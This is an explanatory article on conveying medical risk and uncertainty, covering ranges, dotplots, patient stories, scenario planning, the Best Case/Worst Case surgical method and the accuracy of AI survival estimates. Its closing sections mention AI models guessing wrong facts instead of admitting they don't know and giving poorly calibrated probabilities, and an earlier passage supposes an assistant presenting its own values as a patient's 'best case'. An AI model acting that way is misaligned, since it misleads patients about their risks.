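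Suppose salting a road costs $1,000 and a freeze on an unsalted road costs $6,000. Salting is then cheaper on average whenever the chance of freezing is above 1 in 6. A forecast low of 34°F could go with a 10% chance of freezing or a 40% chance, so the forecast low alone isn't enough to decide whether to salt.

*Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from the same laboratory, reports that numerical uncertainty estimates help people who did not go beyond high school as much as they help graduates, and that they limit the harm a wrong forecast does. But the benefit may not extend to every situation. In two studies of tornado warnings, maps with probabilities led to more protective action than ordinary warnings only when the chance of a tornado was above about 50 or 60%. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (LeClerc, 2014) also found that people consistently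 made better decisions with uncertainty estimates, but that the best way to express them depended on the situation.

These experiments mostly compared forecasts that included uncertainty with forecasts that didn't. They give good reason not to tell the woman "you will manage alone for 10 months" when the actual time could be anywhere from 5 to 24. They provide little evidence on whether a probability such as "15 in 100" also needs a range.

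### Showing what lies between the ends

A range gives only its two ends, so readers have to guess how likely the values in between are. The Washington review describes a study in which most people assumed that values near the middle were more likely, but people with low numeracy imagined a flatter spread. Assuming an even spread can badly mislead someone. If the woman spread the chances evenly between 5 and 24 months, she would think she had about a 60% chance of still managing alone after a year, when the chance in her invented figures is 35%.

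A quantile dotplot deals with this by showing the distribution as dots that people can count. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance, and the dots pile up where outcomes are most likely. For the woman, 13 dots would fall before the end of the first year and 7 after it. In a study of bus arrival times, people made better decisions about when to be at the stop if they saw information about uncertainty instead of a single arrival time. Dotplots were among the best formats, although a sentence giving a probability did about as well at some probability levels.

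Hypothetical outcome plots animate possible outcomes one after another. The review cites evidence that they help people see a trend better than error bars, the lines that mark a range on a chart. However, that comparison did not include plain text. In a study of shipping decisions and ice thickness that did, people made much the same decisions with three kinds of static chart as with a sentence giving a probability.

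Pictures can also create mistakes of their own. Savelli and Joslyn drew the range for a day's high and low temperatures as a bracket, and some participants thought it showed the temperature rising and falling over the day. Hardly anyone made this mistake when the range appeared only in words. An assistant that replies in text can borrow the idea of the dotplot without the picture:

> "Of 20 people like you who decline, 2 can no longer manage alone after 5 months, 10 after 10 months, 13 after a year and 18 after two years."

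Simulated experience lets people go through many imaginary outcomes. In an early experiment, farmers in Zimbabwe with little or no formal education in mathematics chose crops and then spun a wheel whose sections matched the chances of a wet or dry year. Their choices improved as they repeated the exercise.

A short simulation can miss rare events. LeClerc cites evidence that people judge an event less likely when they experience how often it occurs than when they read its probability. If the woman simulated "no operation" 20 times, with a 5% chance of death each time, she would have a 36% chance of never seeing a death. A simulation should therefore run long enough that rare events are likely to appear, or show the full count as well.

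### When a range is not the honest answer

Like a single number, a range can make an estimate seem more certain than it is. A range calculated from 100 patients accounts only for chance in which patients were in the sample. If this hospital treats frailer people than the hospital that kept the records, the true death rate could easily be above 22 in 100, and the range would give the woman false confidence. A range that an assistant produces from memory is even less reliable, because language models often misjudge how wide a distribution is.

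A range can also be too wide to help. "Between 1 and 60 in 100" may be true, but it would support almost any decision, and readers can pick whichever end matches their hopes or fears. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* reports that people may respond better to narrow ranges than to wide ones, which gives an adviser a reason to claim more precision than the evidence allows. When a range is that wide, it is better to say that there are no good figures. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* likewise tells scientists to state explicitly when they cannot assess a probability.

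For some decisions, such as an unusual career move, people can list what might happen but cannot put meaningful numbers on it. *Theories of Uncertainty Communication* (Lammers, Ferrari and colleagues, 2024) calls this deep uncertainty and recommends scenarios for it. There is little direct evidence for this advice, since almost all of the 413 experimental studies it reviews dealt with uncertainty that can be expressed in numbers.

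## How do stories about outcomes change what people believe and choose?

The woman of 78 can learn from the figures how many people come to need daily help. A story can give her some idea of what it is like to wait for a carer before she can get dressed, which the figures don't describe.

### What a story adds

*Beyond Fracture Probability* describes a similar gap in the calculators doctors use to predict broken bones. A patient may learn that she has a 15% chance of a fracture, but not that more than half of people who break a hip don't regain their earlier mobility within a year. The article compares this to telling someone their risk of a heart attack without mentioning that heart attacks can kill. Adding more numbers, such as the mobility figure, can fill only part of this gap.

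Stories can also make information more vivid. Bennett, von Wagner and Robb (2015), in *Supplementing factual information with patient narratives in the cancer screening context*, interviewed 19 people who had read both facts and stories about bowel cancer screening. Many found the stories reassuring and easy to relate to. Some thought them more persuasive than the facts, but did not see this as manipulative. (People don't always notice when something sways them, so this is weak evidence that the stories were harmless.)

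The effect of stories on how long people study the facts may depend on the medium. In one experiment, adding patients' stories to a video decision aid led people to spend more time searching it for information, but adding them to a written aid led people to spend less. AI assistants mostly reply in text, so including stories may lead users to spend less time on the facts.

Stories don't always help people predict their own feelings, although that is perhaps the best reason to tell them. Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2014), in *Using Experience Narratives to Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors*, asked 366 people about ten common medical events, such as giving blood. For six of the events, people who had never been through them expected more discomfort than others had felt. Reading four stories about the event did not correct this, and for two events it made the predictions worse.

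The team then tried stories chosen to counter the usual error, and Shaffer, Focella and colleagues (2015) report in *Experience Narratives Targeting the Direction of Bias Reduce Affective Forecasting Errors* that these worked better. People overestimated the discomfort of eight events, and the stories reduced the error for five of them. But the researchers had to know in advance which way people were wrong. An assistant that didn't know this could make the woman's prediction worse by describing life with daily help.

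In another part of the 2015 study, students held a hand in ice water, which hurt more than they had expected. Stories about the pain corrected their predictions. Reassuring stories did not, but students who read them found the water less unpleasant. A reassuring story may therefore help someone get through an operation they have already chosen, but it does not help someone who is still deciding.

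### Stories about outcomes, experiences and decisions

Shaffer and Zikmund-Fisher (2013), in *All Stories Are Not Alike*, argue that researchers disagree about patient narratives partly because they treat very different stories as one thing. They sort narratives by purpose, emotional tone and content. There are three kinds of content, and the woman could hear any of them from another patient:

- An outcome narrative tells how things turned out: "I had the operation and I'm back in my own flat."
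- An experience narrative describes what the illness or treatment was like: "For three weeks I couldn't get out of a chair by myself."
- A process narrative is about how someone decided: "I asked how many of the surgeon's patients had gone home, and then I talked to my daughter."

An outcome narrative adds almost nothing to a good count of outcomes, because the count already includes people like the speaker. Process and experience narratives contain information that the count lacks. *Do Personal Stories Make Patient Decision Aids More Effective?* (Shaffer, Brodney and colleagues, 2021) describes research on early breast cancer in which process narratives led people to spend longer searching a decision aid. Experience narratives made people more confident in their hypothetical choice and feel better informed, though they may not have been better informed.

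Their paper reviews the evidence for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards. It covers 170 articles from 2013 to 2019, but only 44 of them dealt with decision aids or patients' decisions, and most of the experiments did not measure things like decisional conflict. The findings point in several directions:

- A pooled analysis of 74 studies found that narratives move beliefs, intentions and behaviour towards the view that the story expresses.
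- People who read a news story about a woman's severe allergic reaction to an over-the-counter medicine used less of that medicine over the next two weeks.
- Other studies found no effect, for example on the uptake of cancer screening.
- Computer-based decision aids with patient stories taught people no more than aids without them, and left users with more decisional conflict.

The review warns that stories can lead people to ignore statistics when they judge a risk. The review team disagreed about the value of stories, but agreed that the evidence does not justify requiring them in decision aids.

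An earlier review for the same standards, by Bekker, Winterbottom and colleagues (2013), found 13 studies that compared decision aids with and without a story. In all 13, the story changed people's judgements or decisions. If the woman realises from a story that she would hate to depend on carers, her choice *should* change, so an effect on decisions does not by itself make stories harmful. But a story might also change how often she thinks something happens, and one person's experience is almost no evidence of that.

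### Testimonials against statistics

Researchers can test this worry by holding the statistics fixed and changing only the stories. In one experiment, prospective jurors in Philadelphia chose between two treatments for angina, a type of chest pain. They read that balloon angioplasty helped 50% of patients and bypass surgery helped 75%. Most also read testimonials from invented patients. Two of the angioplasty patients had benefited and two had not. For bypass surgery, one group read about three successes and one failure, which matched the 75%, and another read about two of each.

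| Testimonials about bypass surgery | Chose bypass surgery |
|---|---|
| None (and none about angioplasty) | 58% |
| Three successes, one failure | 37% |
| Two successes, two failures | 34% |

The mix of stories made no significant difference in this study, but including stories at all seems to have had a large effect. In a companion study with fewer testimonials about angioplasty, the mix did affect choices, with 44% choosing surgery when the stories matched the statistics and 30% when they did not.

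The table suggests that an assistant can't make stories fair just by matching them to the figures, since even a matched set moved about a fifth of the participants away from surgery. The stories clearly weren't a neutral illustration of the numbers, though nobody can say that 58% was the right share, because some people would reasonably prefer the less invasive treatment.

One way to reduce the influence of stories is to make the numbers more prominent. In *Reducing the influence of anecdotal reasoning on people's health care decisions*, Fagerlin, Wang and Ubel (2005) gave people the same choice between treatments. When the cure rates appeared only in prose, 41% chose surgery after reading representative stories and 20% after reading unrepresentative ones. When people also saw the rates in a pictograph (an icon array) and took a short quiz on them, the shares were 38% and 44%, which was not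 a significant difference. A second study tested the pictograph and the quiz separately. The pictograph raised the share choosing surgery from 27% to 40%, while the quiz had no effect.

### One patient named Jamie

Later experiments give less support for using pictures. In *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (Line, Jaramillo and colleagues, 2024), participants read about an invented clinical trial in which vitamin B-12 injections relieved chronic headaches in 87.3% of 1,000 patients. Some also read about Jamie, a patient in the trial whose headaches persisted. She had no side effects and was already counted among the 12.7% whom the injections didn't help, so her story added no evidence about how well the treatment worked.

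Participants who read about Jamie still rated the injections as less effective and were less willing to try them. Adding a happy version of her story to the statistics made no difference. In another experiment, people received both versions, and the happy one did not reliably cancel the effect of the sad one.

The team then showed some of 1,539 participants an icon array of 100 patients, with Jamie circled among the failures. The array raised people's opinion of the treatment by about two thirds as much as Jamie's story lowered it, but her story lowered it just as much with the array as without it. A reader who saw both would still end up with a lower opinion than someone who saw only the number.

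One objection is that people in conversation assume a speaker mentions something because it matters, so a researcher who picks out a failure from a successful trial may seem to be hinting at a problem. Line and colleagues reply that the happy story should then have had an effect too. But even if the objection is right, the happy story might have had no effect, because it told readers only what they already expected.

 

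Another experiment, with 1,408 people, addressed this objection by placing the story before a real decision aid, well ahead of the questions. Stories about bad experiences with epidurals and hormonal contraceptive coils still made people less willing to use or recommend them, though the effect was smaller. The stories described side effects, so some of the reluctance may have been reasonable.

*The Role of Information Visualisation and Anecdotal Evidence* reports that an icon array reduced the influence of anecdotes on how effective medical students thought a heart pill was, but not on their willingness to prescribe it. An assistant that tells a story should still show the full count of outcomes beside it, but can't rely on the count to undo the story's influence.

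### Why detailed scenarios seem likely

The problem extends beyond stories about real patients to scenarios that an assistant makes up. Each added detail makes such a scenario less probable, because more things have to happen together, but often makes it seem more probable to readers.

This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. In *Extensional versus intuitive reasoning* (1983), the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey. They asked whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. The second can't be more probable, because it requires the first to be true. Yet 58% chose it. When the age belonged to an unrelated Mr G., the share making the mistake fell to 29%. Age seems to explain a heart attack, which makes the combined description more convincing.

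Stating a motive has a similar effect. Other students ranked the likelihood of what the police might discover about a businessman under investigation. 23% thought it more likely that he had killed an employee than that he was a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the description said he had killed the employee "to prevent him from talking to the police", although he could have had many other motives for the killing.

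Some of these answers might come from misunderstanding the statements. A student who sees both statements about Mr F. could take the shorter one to mean that he is *not* over 55. *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on forecasting, describes an experiment that avoids this problem by showing each of two groups of professional forecasters only one statement. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. The other estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a suspension, and gave higher figures.

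Suppose a man asks an assistant whether to leave his job and open a bakery. It describes how he could find affordable premises, break even in the first year and earn more than his old salary in the second. If each step has a 70% chance once the previous one has happened, there are four ways the story can end:

| Ending | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| He finds no affordable premises | 0.3 | 30% |
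| He opens but does not break even | 0.7 × 0.3 | 21% |
| He breaks even but earns less than before | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 | 15% |
| All three steps succeed | 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 | 34% |

The man has about a two in three chance of falling short, even though every step of the success story is likely. An assistant could still honestly call success the most likely scenario, because each of the other three endings is less likely. If the story had six such steps, his chance of success would be only 12%.

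Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did.

Listing the ways in which something could happen also makes it seem likelier. People give a higher probability that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than of "natural causes", though the two mean the same. *Support Theory* (1994), by Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains this by proposing that people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. If *s* is the strength of the evidence that a description brings to mind, the judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

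*s*(H) / [*s*(H) + *s*(A)]

If "a serious complication" brings to mind evidence with a strength of 20, and "no serious complication" brings to mind evidence with a strength of 80, the judged risk is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If the description "an infection, a blood clot or another serious complication" raises the first strength to 40, the judged risk becomes 40 out of 120, or 33%, even though the operation is the same.

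The theory does not fit every case. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found that people's probabilities for two complementary events can add up to less than 100% as well as more. The effects of unpacking and the conjunction fallacy tend to be weaker when people think about frequencies. This gives an assistant a reason to attach "34 of 100 people" to a scenario instead of "a 34% chance", even though readers judge the two to be about equally large.

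### Do scenarios broaden people's thinking?

Companies and governments use scenarios mostly to prepare for a wider range of events, rather than to estimate probabilities. Planners tend to focus on one expected future, and descriptions of several others can make them prepare for events they would have dismissed. Scenarios could help the man with the bakery in a similar way. If he has thought only about success, hearing about the three ways to fall short should make failure, which has a true chance of 66%, seem more likely to him. This effect can therefore correct people who started out too confident, even though it misleads others.

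In a study described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the political scientist Philip Tetlock asked experts to work through detailed scenarios for the future of countries such as Canada, where Quebec might have seceded. Each future seemed more plausible once the experts had thought it through, but they did not lower their estimates for the others to match, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The exercise distorted the judgements of flexible thinkers, who were usually the better forecasters, more than those of experts committed to one big theory. Scenarios may therefore do the most harm to people who readily imagine alternatives, who may also need them least.

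Scenarios can also make everyday business forecasts and production decisions worse. Paul Goodwin, Sinan Gönül and Dilek Önkal found this in experiments where people predicted demand for products and decided how much to produce, with or without optimistic and pessimistic scenarios. However, the participants had past sales figures to work from, so they needed little imagination to forecast well. Someone considering an unusual career move has no such record, and a patient whose surgeon describes the best and worst cases wants to know more than the expected number.

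## Can best-case and worst-case scenarios do what percentages cannot?

The surgeon Gretchen Schwarze and her colleagues at the University of Wisconsin developed a method called Best Case/Worst Case for frail patients facing a major operation, like the 78-year-old woman. A surgeon using it describes a good, a bad and a likely course of events for each option while drawing a simple diagram.

### How the method works

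The University of Wisconsin Department of Surgery's *Navigating Major Surgery* describes the diagram. Each option gets a vertical line, with a star at the top for the best case, a box at the bottom for the worst case and an oval for the most likely one. With the woman of 78, the conversation would go roughly like this:

1. The surgeon draws one line for the operation and one for declining it.
2. Starting with the operation, the surgeon describes what would happen if everything went well. The story begins with her health now, goes through the treatment and the first weeks, and ends with how she would be living months later.
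3. The surgeon describes the worst case in the same way.
4. The surgeon uses what is known about her own health to describe the most likely case, and draws the oval nearer to the star or to the box.
5. The surgeon does the same for declining, and writes a few words beside each mark.
6. The surgeon asks what she thinks of these futures, and recommends the option that best fits her goals.

With the invented figures from earlier, the finished sheet might contain these notes:

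| | Operation | No operation |
|---|---|---|
| Best case (star) | Two weeks in hospital. By spring she lives alone as before. | She goes home this week and still manages alone in a year. |
| Most likely (oval) | A week in intensive care and a month of rehabilitation. She needs help until summer, then lives alone again. | Within several months she needs a carer every day to help her wash and dress. |
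| Worst case (box) | She gets pneumonia and dies after three weeks on a ventilator. | She needs help within weeks and dies before the year is out. |

### What a percentage leaves out

Schwarze explained the reasons for the method in a 2017 podcast interview with the palliative care doctors Eric Widera and Alex Smith. When she tells a patient that an operation carries a 50% chance of death, she means that the patient may spend three weeks in intensive care without ever waking up, until the family agrees to stop treatment. In twenty years as a surgeon, she had seen only four people die on the operating table. But the patient may take the same number to mean a 50% chance of going home the next day.

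Schwarze thinks this also causes conflict after surgery. A surgeon lists the complications, the patient agrees to the operation, and the surgeon concludes that the patient has accepted weeks on a ventilator if necessary. But she may have thought of the complications like car accidents, as something that wouldn't happen to her. If the patient hears beforehand that even the best case includes ten days in intensive care, she can say she wouldn't accept that, and the surgeon can reconsider. Families may also recognise the worst case sooner if they have heard it described. Otherwise they tend to see a pneumonia, an infection and a bleeding stomach as separate problems that doctors will fix one by one.

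This is a convincing case against giving mortality figures alone, but it doesn't show that surgeons should leave them out. "15 of 100 people die, most of them after weeks in intensive care" gives both the count and some idea of the experience. Schwarze told Smith that "we don't love using the numbers", and the American College of Surgeons' *Best Case/Worst Case Framework for Communicating Bad News* recommends the method partly because it avoids "bombarding patients with statistics". Three counts out of 100 are much easier to take in than a long list of complication rates, which may well overwhelm people. Schwarze borrowed the idea from planners at the oil company Shell, who needed economists' probabilities to build their stories.

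### What the studies have found

The weakest evidence comes from focus groups. In *Best Case/Worst Case for the Trauma ICU*, researchers used feedback from 48 trauma clinicians in Wisconsin, Texas and Oregon to adapt the method for intensive care. Such feedback can make a tool more practical, but it cannot show whether patients would understand more.

In a study published in 2017, Schwarze's team trained 25 surgeons and recorded their discussions with 32 patients aged 68 to 95, about 70% of whom had at least two other illnesses. Twelve discussions took place before the training and the rest afterwards. The median score on a standard scale of shared decision-making rose from 41% to 74%, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors. It called the study "far too small" for firm numerical conclusions. The study also had no untrained comparison group, and the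 scale rates the surgeon's behaviour, so a surgeon who has just learned to ask about preferences will score higher whether or not the patient understands the options better.

The team also visited families at home. Schwarze recalls that people fetched the diagram from a drawer to show how it had helped them. One woman had taken it around the country to explain to relatives why her uncle, who had since died, had received the care he did. These are only anecdotes, but people seem unlikely to keep and share a mortality rate in the same way.

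In a randomised study, *Communication Frameworks for Palliative Surgical Consultations* (Blumenthaler, Robinson and colleagues, 2023), people with advanced cancer watched two videos of a surgeon discussing treatment, one using Best Case/Worst Case and the other using ordinary risk-benefit talk. Of the 58 who finished, 22 preferred the Best Case/Worst Case surgeon, 21 preferred the other surgeon and 15 had no preference. On average, patients rated the Best Case/Worst Case surgeon slightly higher for listening (4.6 against 4.3) and for trustworthiness (4.3 against 4.0). Those who trusted the medical profession less were more likely to prefer Best Case/Worst Case.

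Patients found the method about as acceptable as the usual one, though with 58 people in the study, the share who prefer it could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 50%. The study mainly measured which surgeon patients liked. As with the comparison of words and numbers, that doesn't show which style helps them choose.

### The large trials

Two large trials could provide much more evidence, but neither team had published its main results by early December 2026. *A Communication Tool to Assist Older Adults Facing Dialysis Choices*, the public record of one trial, lists it as completed in February 2026 with 407 participants aged 60 and over, and gives no results. The researchers trained some kidney specialists in the method and put others on a waiting list, so the trial should show whether the training changes their patients' care and quality of life.

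The other trial introduced a daily version of the method at eight American trauma centres in random order. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *A Communication Tool to Improve Communication in the ICU* describes a plan to follow about 4,500 patients and survey 1,500 relatives about the quality of communication. The researchers also wanted to know whether the method shortens stays in intensive care and reduces distress among staff.

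So far the team has reported only how the method's introduction went. *Best Case/Worst Case Communication Tool for Trauma Intensive Care Units* (Fritz, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the method reached 1,354 of 1,849 eligible patients. Clinicians said it helped families see how serious an injury was and made later bad news less of a shock. One nurse noticed that the idea of a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck) no longer startled relatives, because they had heard every day that it might happen. The researchers had no direct reports from families.

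After 12 months, seven of the eight centres had stopped using the diagram, although four of those seven reported that staff still talked to families in terms of best and worst cases. Using the diagram took only a minute or two per patient, but busy teams treated it as an extra, and one doctor skipped it on a day with 21 patients. An AI assistant would not have this problem, since it can write out six scenarios in seconds.

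### Turning a survival curve into scenarios

Best Case/Worst Case lets the surgeon decide how good the best case should be. One surgeon might describe an outcome that happens to 1 patient in 10, and another might describe one that happens to 1 in 1,000. If there are records of earlier patients, an adviser can fix this by defining the best case as, for example, the outcome that 1 in 10 of those patients matched or exceeded.

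Take a man with advanced cancer whose median survival is 12 months, meaning that half of patients like him are still alive after a year. If the risk of dying stays the same every month, the share still alive halves every 12 months, to 50% after one year, 25% after two and 12.5% after three. After *t* months it is

share alive = (1/2)^(*t*/12)

To find out when a tenth of patients have died, set the share alive to 0.9 and solve for *t*. This gives 12 × log₂(1/0.9), or 1.8 months. The other points follow in the same way:

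| Share who have died | Time | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8 months | 0.15 |
| 25% | 5.0 months | 0.42 |
| 50% | 12 months | 1 |
| 75% | 24 months | 2 |
| 90% | 39.9 months | 3.3 |

With a median survival of 12 months, about one in ten people die within 2 months, half live between 5 and 24 months, and one in ten live beyond 40 months. These times are fixed multiples of the median, so they would all be half as long if the median were 6 months.

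The Australian oncologists Belinda Kiely, Martin Stockler and their colleagues use a rounded version that a doctor can work out at the bedside. In their worst case, about a tenth of patients die within a sixth to a quarter of the median survival time. About half live for between half and double the median, and in the best case about a tenth live for at least three to four times the median. A constant risk of death would give similar shares. About 11% of patients would die within a sixth of the median and 16% within a quarter, 46% would live for between half and double the median, and 12.5% would reach three times the median and 6% four times.

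The result depends heavily on the assumption about risk. If the man's risk of dying instead grew steadily from zero as the disease advanced, with the same median of 12 months, a tenth of patients would die within 5 months, half would live between 8 and 17 months, and a tenth would live beyond 22 months. The best case would then be 22 months instead of 40. After major surgery, the risk is often highest in the first weeks, which gives the survival curve a different shape again. An assistant should therefore take the scenarios from an actual survival curve when it has one, and use multiples of the median only as a rough substitute.

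"Most likely" is also a poor name for the middle scenario here. If the man's risk of dying stays constant, the month in which he is most likely to die is the first, with a chance of about 6%, compared with 3% for the twelfth, even though death that early is not typical. It is better to describe the middle half of patients and to say that it is half. The 78-year-old woman was also given a range of 5 to 24 months, for how long she would manage alone, but that range covered 80 people in 100 rather than the 50 covered by his.

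### Do the extra scenarios help?

*Effects of prognostic communication strategies on prognostic perceptions, treatment decisions and end-of-life* (van der Velden, Smets and colleagues, 2024) reports a Dutch experiment that tested scenarios of this kind on 1,036 people who had never had cancer. Each participant watched one of eight videos of an oncologist talking to a man with incurable oesophageal cancer, and imagined being the patient. In six of the videos, the oncologist gave a prognosis, in either numbers or words. Some viewers heard only a standard scenario, based on median survival. Others also heard a best case, or both a best and a worst case. The best case was based on the survival time that the luckiest tenth of patients exceed, and the worst case on the time within which the unluckiest tenth die.

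The extra scenarios had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured, but numbers did:

| | Numbers | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived likelihood of dying within a year with chemotherapy (0 to 100) | 65 | 56 |
| Felt informed enough to decide (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Chose chemotherapy | 45% | 61% |

A possible reason for the difference in choices is that "some time" sounds like more than "6 months".

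van der Velden and colleagues take the higher estimates of the risk of death as a sign of better understanding, because patients tend to be too optimistic, though they admit that this is open to question. It is. Median survival with chemotherapy was 11 months, so slightly more than half of such patients die within a year, or about 53% if the risk is constant. The average answer of people who heard only words was closer to this than the answer of those who heard numbers. (They were marking a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", so the answers may not be percentages.)

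The lack of an effect from adding best and worst cases is weaker evidence against them than it seems. The main question was how likely the patient was to die within a year. The median already answers that, and learning that a tenth of patients live much longer gives no reason to change the answer. The standard scenario also told viewers that half of patients live longer than 11 months, and 60% of participants remembered hearing additional scenarios in videos that didn't contain any. None of the questions tested whether people knew how much survival varies, which is what the extra scenarios are meant to show. *A scoping review of practice recommendations for clinicians' communication of uncertainty* cites an experiment that did test this, in which cancer patients had a more realistic idea of the variation in survival when someone explicitly discussed it.

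The Dutch study also compared two ways of giving no prognosis. Viewers felt better informed when the oncologist explained that survival was unpredictable (3.1 out of 5) than when the oncologist didn't discuss it (2.7). Viewers who heard a prognosis felt better informed still (3.7). An assistant that has no usable figures should therefore tell the user that it has none.

### The same stories with different odds

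The most serious weakness of best-case and worst-case scenarios is that they don't show how often each one happens. For the woman of 78, a surgeon could fill in the same diagram for a second operation that is three times as deadly as the first. After the first operation, 15 of 100 people die within the year, 15 need daily help and 70 live independently. After the hypothetical second one, 45 die, 5 need daily help and 50 live independently. In both, the worst case is death in intensive care and the most likely case is a return to her own flat.

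But if she values a life with daily help at 0.4, she should accept the first operation and refuse the second. Declining scores 0.59, as before, while the first operation scores 0.76 and the second 0.52. She couldn't have learned this from the diagram, because the position of the oval is only a rough hint about which end is nearer and can't distinguish a 15% chance of death from a 45% chance.

Attaching a count to each scenario fixes this without losing the description. An assistant could tell the man with cancer:

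> "Of 100 people in your situation, about 10 die within 2 months, often after becoming too ill to leave bed. About 50 live 5 to 24 months, and many of them have some good months before they weaken. About 10 live longer than 40 months. The other 30 fall between these groups. You could put your papers in order now, in case you are among the first 10, and still book the holiday you mentioned for the summer."

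None of the studies above compared the full Best Case/Worst Case diagram with and without counts, so the case for adding counts to the diagram depends on this reasoning and on the evidence that people need numbers to judge how often something happens.

### Hope and the words "best case"

Some of the trauma clinicians worried that families would take a written best case as a promise. Their fear is reasonable, because describing an event can make it seem more likely. Van der Velden and colleagues also cite observational research in which oncologists commonly described best cases and used vague language, and warn that this may lead patients to overestimate how long they will live. In their own experiment, people who heard the standard and best cases rated death within a year with chemotherapy as slightly less likely than people who heard only the standard case (58 against 63), and more of them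 chose chemotherapy (56% against 49%). Both differences could be due to chance, but they are in the direction the clinicians feared, so an assistant should not give a best case without a worst case.

"Best" can also mean different things to different people. Fritz and colleagues found that some clinicians at first said the best case was for the family to accept comfort care, which relieves symptoms without trying to prolong life. The trainers had to explain that they meant the most favourable plausible result of the current treatment. An AI assistant could make the same mistake and present its own view of what the woman should want as her "best case". Plain descriptions such as "if recovery goes well" make this mistake less likely.

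### A method built for someone who knows the patient

Schwarze, Zelenski and colleagues designed the original method for face-to-face conversations between clinicians and patients (*Best Case/Worst Case*, 2020). They later adapted it for calls with the families of COVID-19 patients, but a clinician still told the stories. Queensland Health also asks healthcare teams to complete its *best case, worst case* form, which has space for three options, together with patients and carers. All the studies of the method described here tested trained clinicians, so their results may not carry over to an AI assistant.

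The difficulty is greatest for the oval, the most likely case. Schwarze told Smith that this is the one that takes all of a surgeon's clinical expertise, because it has to fit the particular patient. A surgeon can see that the woman gets out of breath crossing the room and has watched many people like her recover or fail to recover. An assistant has only what she has typed, and she may not think to mention her breathing.

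An assistant could still describe the best and worst cases in general terms, give counts for a named group of patients, and leave the rest to the woman's surgeon. The Wisconsin team has tested a list of questions that older patients can take to a surgeon, and two of its headings are "What should I expect if everything goes well?" and "What happens if things go wrong?" An assistant could help the woman prepare to ask both questions about the operation, and then about going home without it.

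## Are an AI assistant's probabilities good enough to give?

An assistant that tells the woman of 78 how many patients die has to get the number from somewhere. It could give her any of these answers, all of them invented:

> "In a national register, 15 of 100 people over 75 died within a year of this operation."

> "A surgical risk calculator estimates your chance of dying within a year at 18 in 100, based on your age, heart disease and kidney function."

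> "I'd put your risk of dying within a year at about 20 in 100."

The register has a published rate, which the assistant only has to find and repeat. The calculator is a statistical model built from patient records and, if validated, tested on other patients. "About 20 in 100" is the assistant's own estimate. If the assistant gives only the number, the woman can't tell which of these three sources it came from.

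### Published rates

An assistant that quotes a rate from memory may be guessing. One way to measure this is a guessing rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know, out of all the factual questions it fails to answer correctly.

A guessing rate leaves out the questions a model gets right, so it doesn't show how many of its answers are wrong. If a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on 6 of the other 10, its guessing rate is 60%. A second model that also gives 6 wrong answers but gets only 40 questions right has a rate of 10%, because the 6 are out of 60.

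It also doesn't measure calibration, since a model that never guessed at facts could still estimate a 15% risk of death for a group of patients in which 30% die.

Looking the rate up is safer than remembering it, but the assistant can find an accurate rate for a different group of patients. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, traced how recent models used the evidence they found when researching forecasting questions. Models sometimes used evidence that matched a question's topic but not the exact case, such as applying one coin's production timeline to a different coin. Several also trusted a specific but unofficial report over a newer official statement. In medicine, an assistant would make the first mistake if it quoted the death rate for planned surgery to someone who needs the same operation as an emergency.

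Assistants are getting better at passing on official medical advice. In *Measuring Consistency Between Large Language Models' Responses to Preventive Care Queries*, Johnson and Gaissmaier tested 35 models on all 142 recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care. The best model matched the official advice in 67% of tests in 2025 and 88% in 2026. In most mismatches, the model gave no definite answer. Where the task force says the evidence is insufficient, the 2026 models matched its advice only 41% of the time, their lowest rate.

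This test assessed whether the advice was correct but did not check the accuracy of any rates. A model can correctly advise a man to have a scan and still give the wrong figure for how many deaths such scans prevent.

### Calculators and the assistant's own medical estimates

A calculator has the advantage that its predictions can be checked against what happened to patients. *Large Language Models are Approximate Survival Estimators* (Zambrano Chaves, Argaw and colleagues, 2026) did this for both a purpose-built statistical model and GPT-5.6-Sol, a general language model. It used the records of patients with five types of cancer from MSK-CHORD, a public research collection, and the Providence hospital network. The statistical model was trained on other patients' records from the same source. GPT-5.6-Sol only read a description of each patient and gave the probability that the patient would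 be alive at half-year intervals up to ten years.

| | Purpose-built model | GPT-5.6-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, lung cancer (MSK-CHORD) | 2.16 years | 2.35 years |
| Average error, prostate cancer (MSK-CHORD) | 6.58 years | 5.52 years |
| Average error, colorectal cancer (Providence) | 6.54 years | 7.71 years |
| Pairs of patients ranked correctly by risk, prostate cancer (MSK-CHORD) | 82% | 75% |
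| Groups with well-calibrated predictions | 6 of 10 | At most 2 of 10 |

GPT-5.6-Sol came surprisingly close to the purpose-built model at predicting survival times, even though it wasn't trained for the task. But for lung cancer, both models were off by more than two years on average, among patients whose recorded survival averaged 2.5 years (about half were still alive when the records ended). Errors that large are too great to justify telling a patient "you have 30 months."

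The language model was worse at identifying which patients were at higher risk, for every cancer in both sources. Its calibration was also poor. It failed the calibration test for all ten groups according to the paper's results, but passed for two according to the discussion. It tended to underestimate survival in later years, so a best case that an assistant calculated from its own survival curve for the man with advanced cancer might well be too short.

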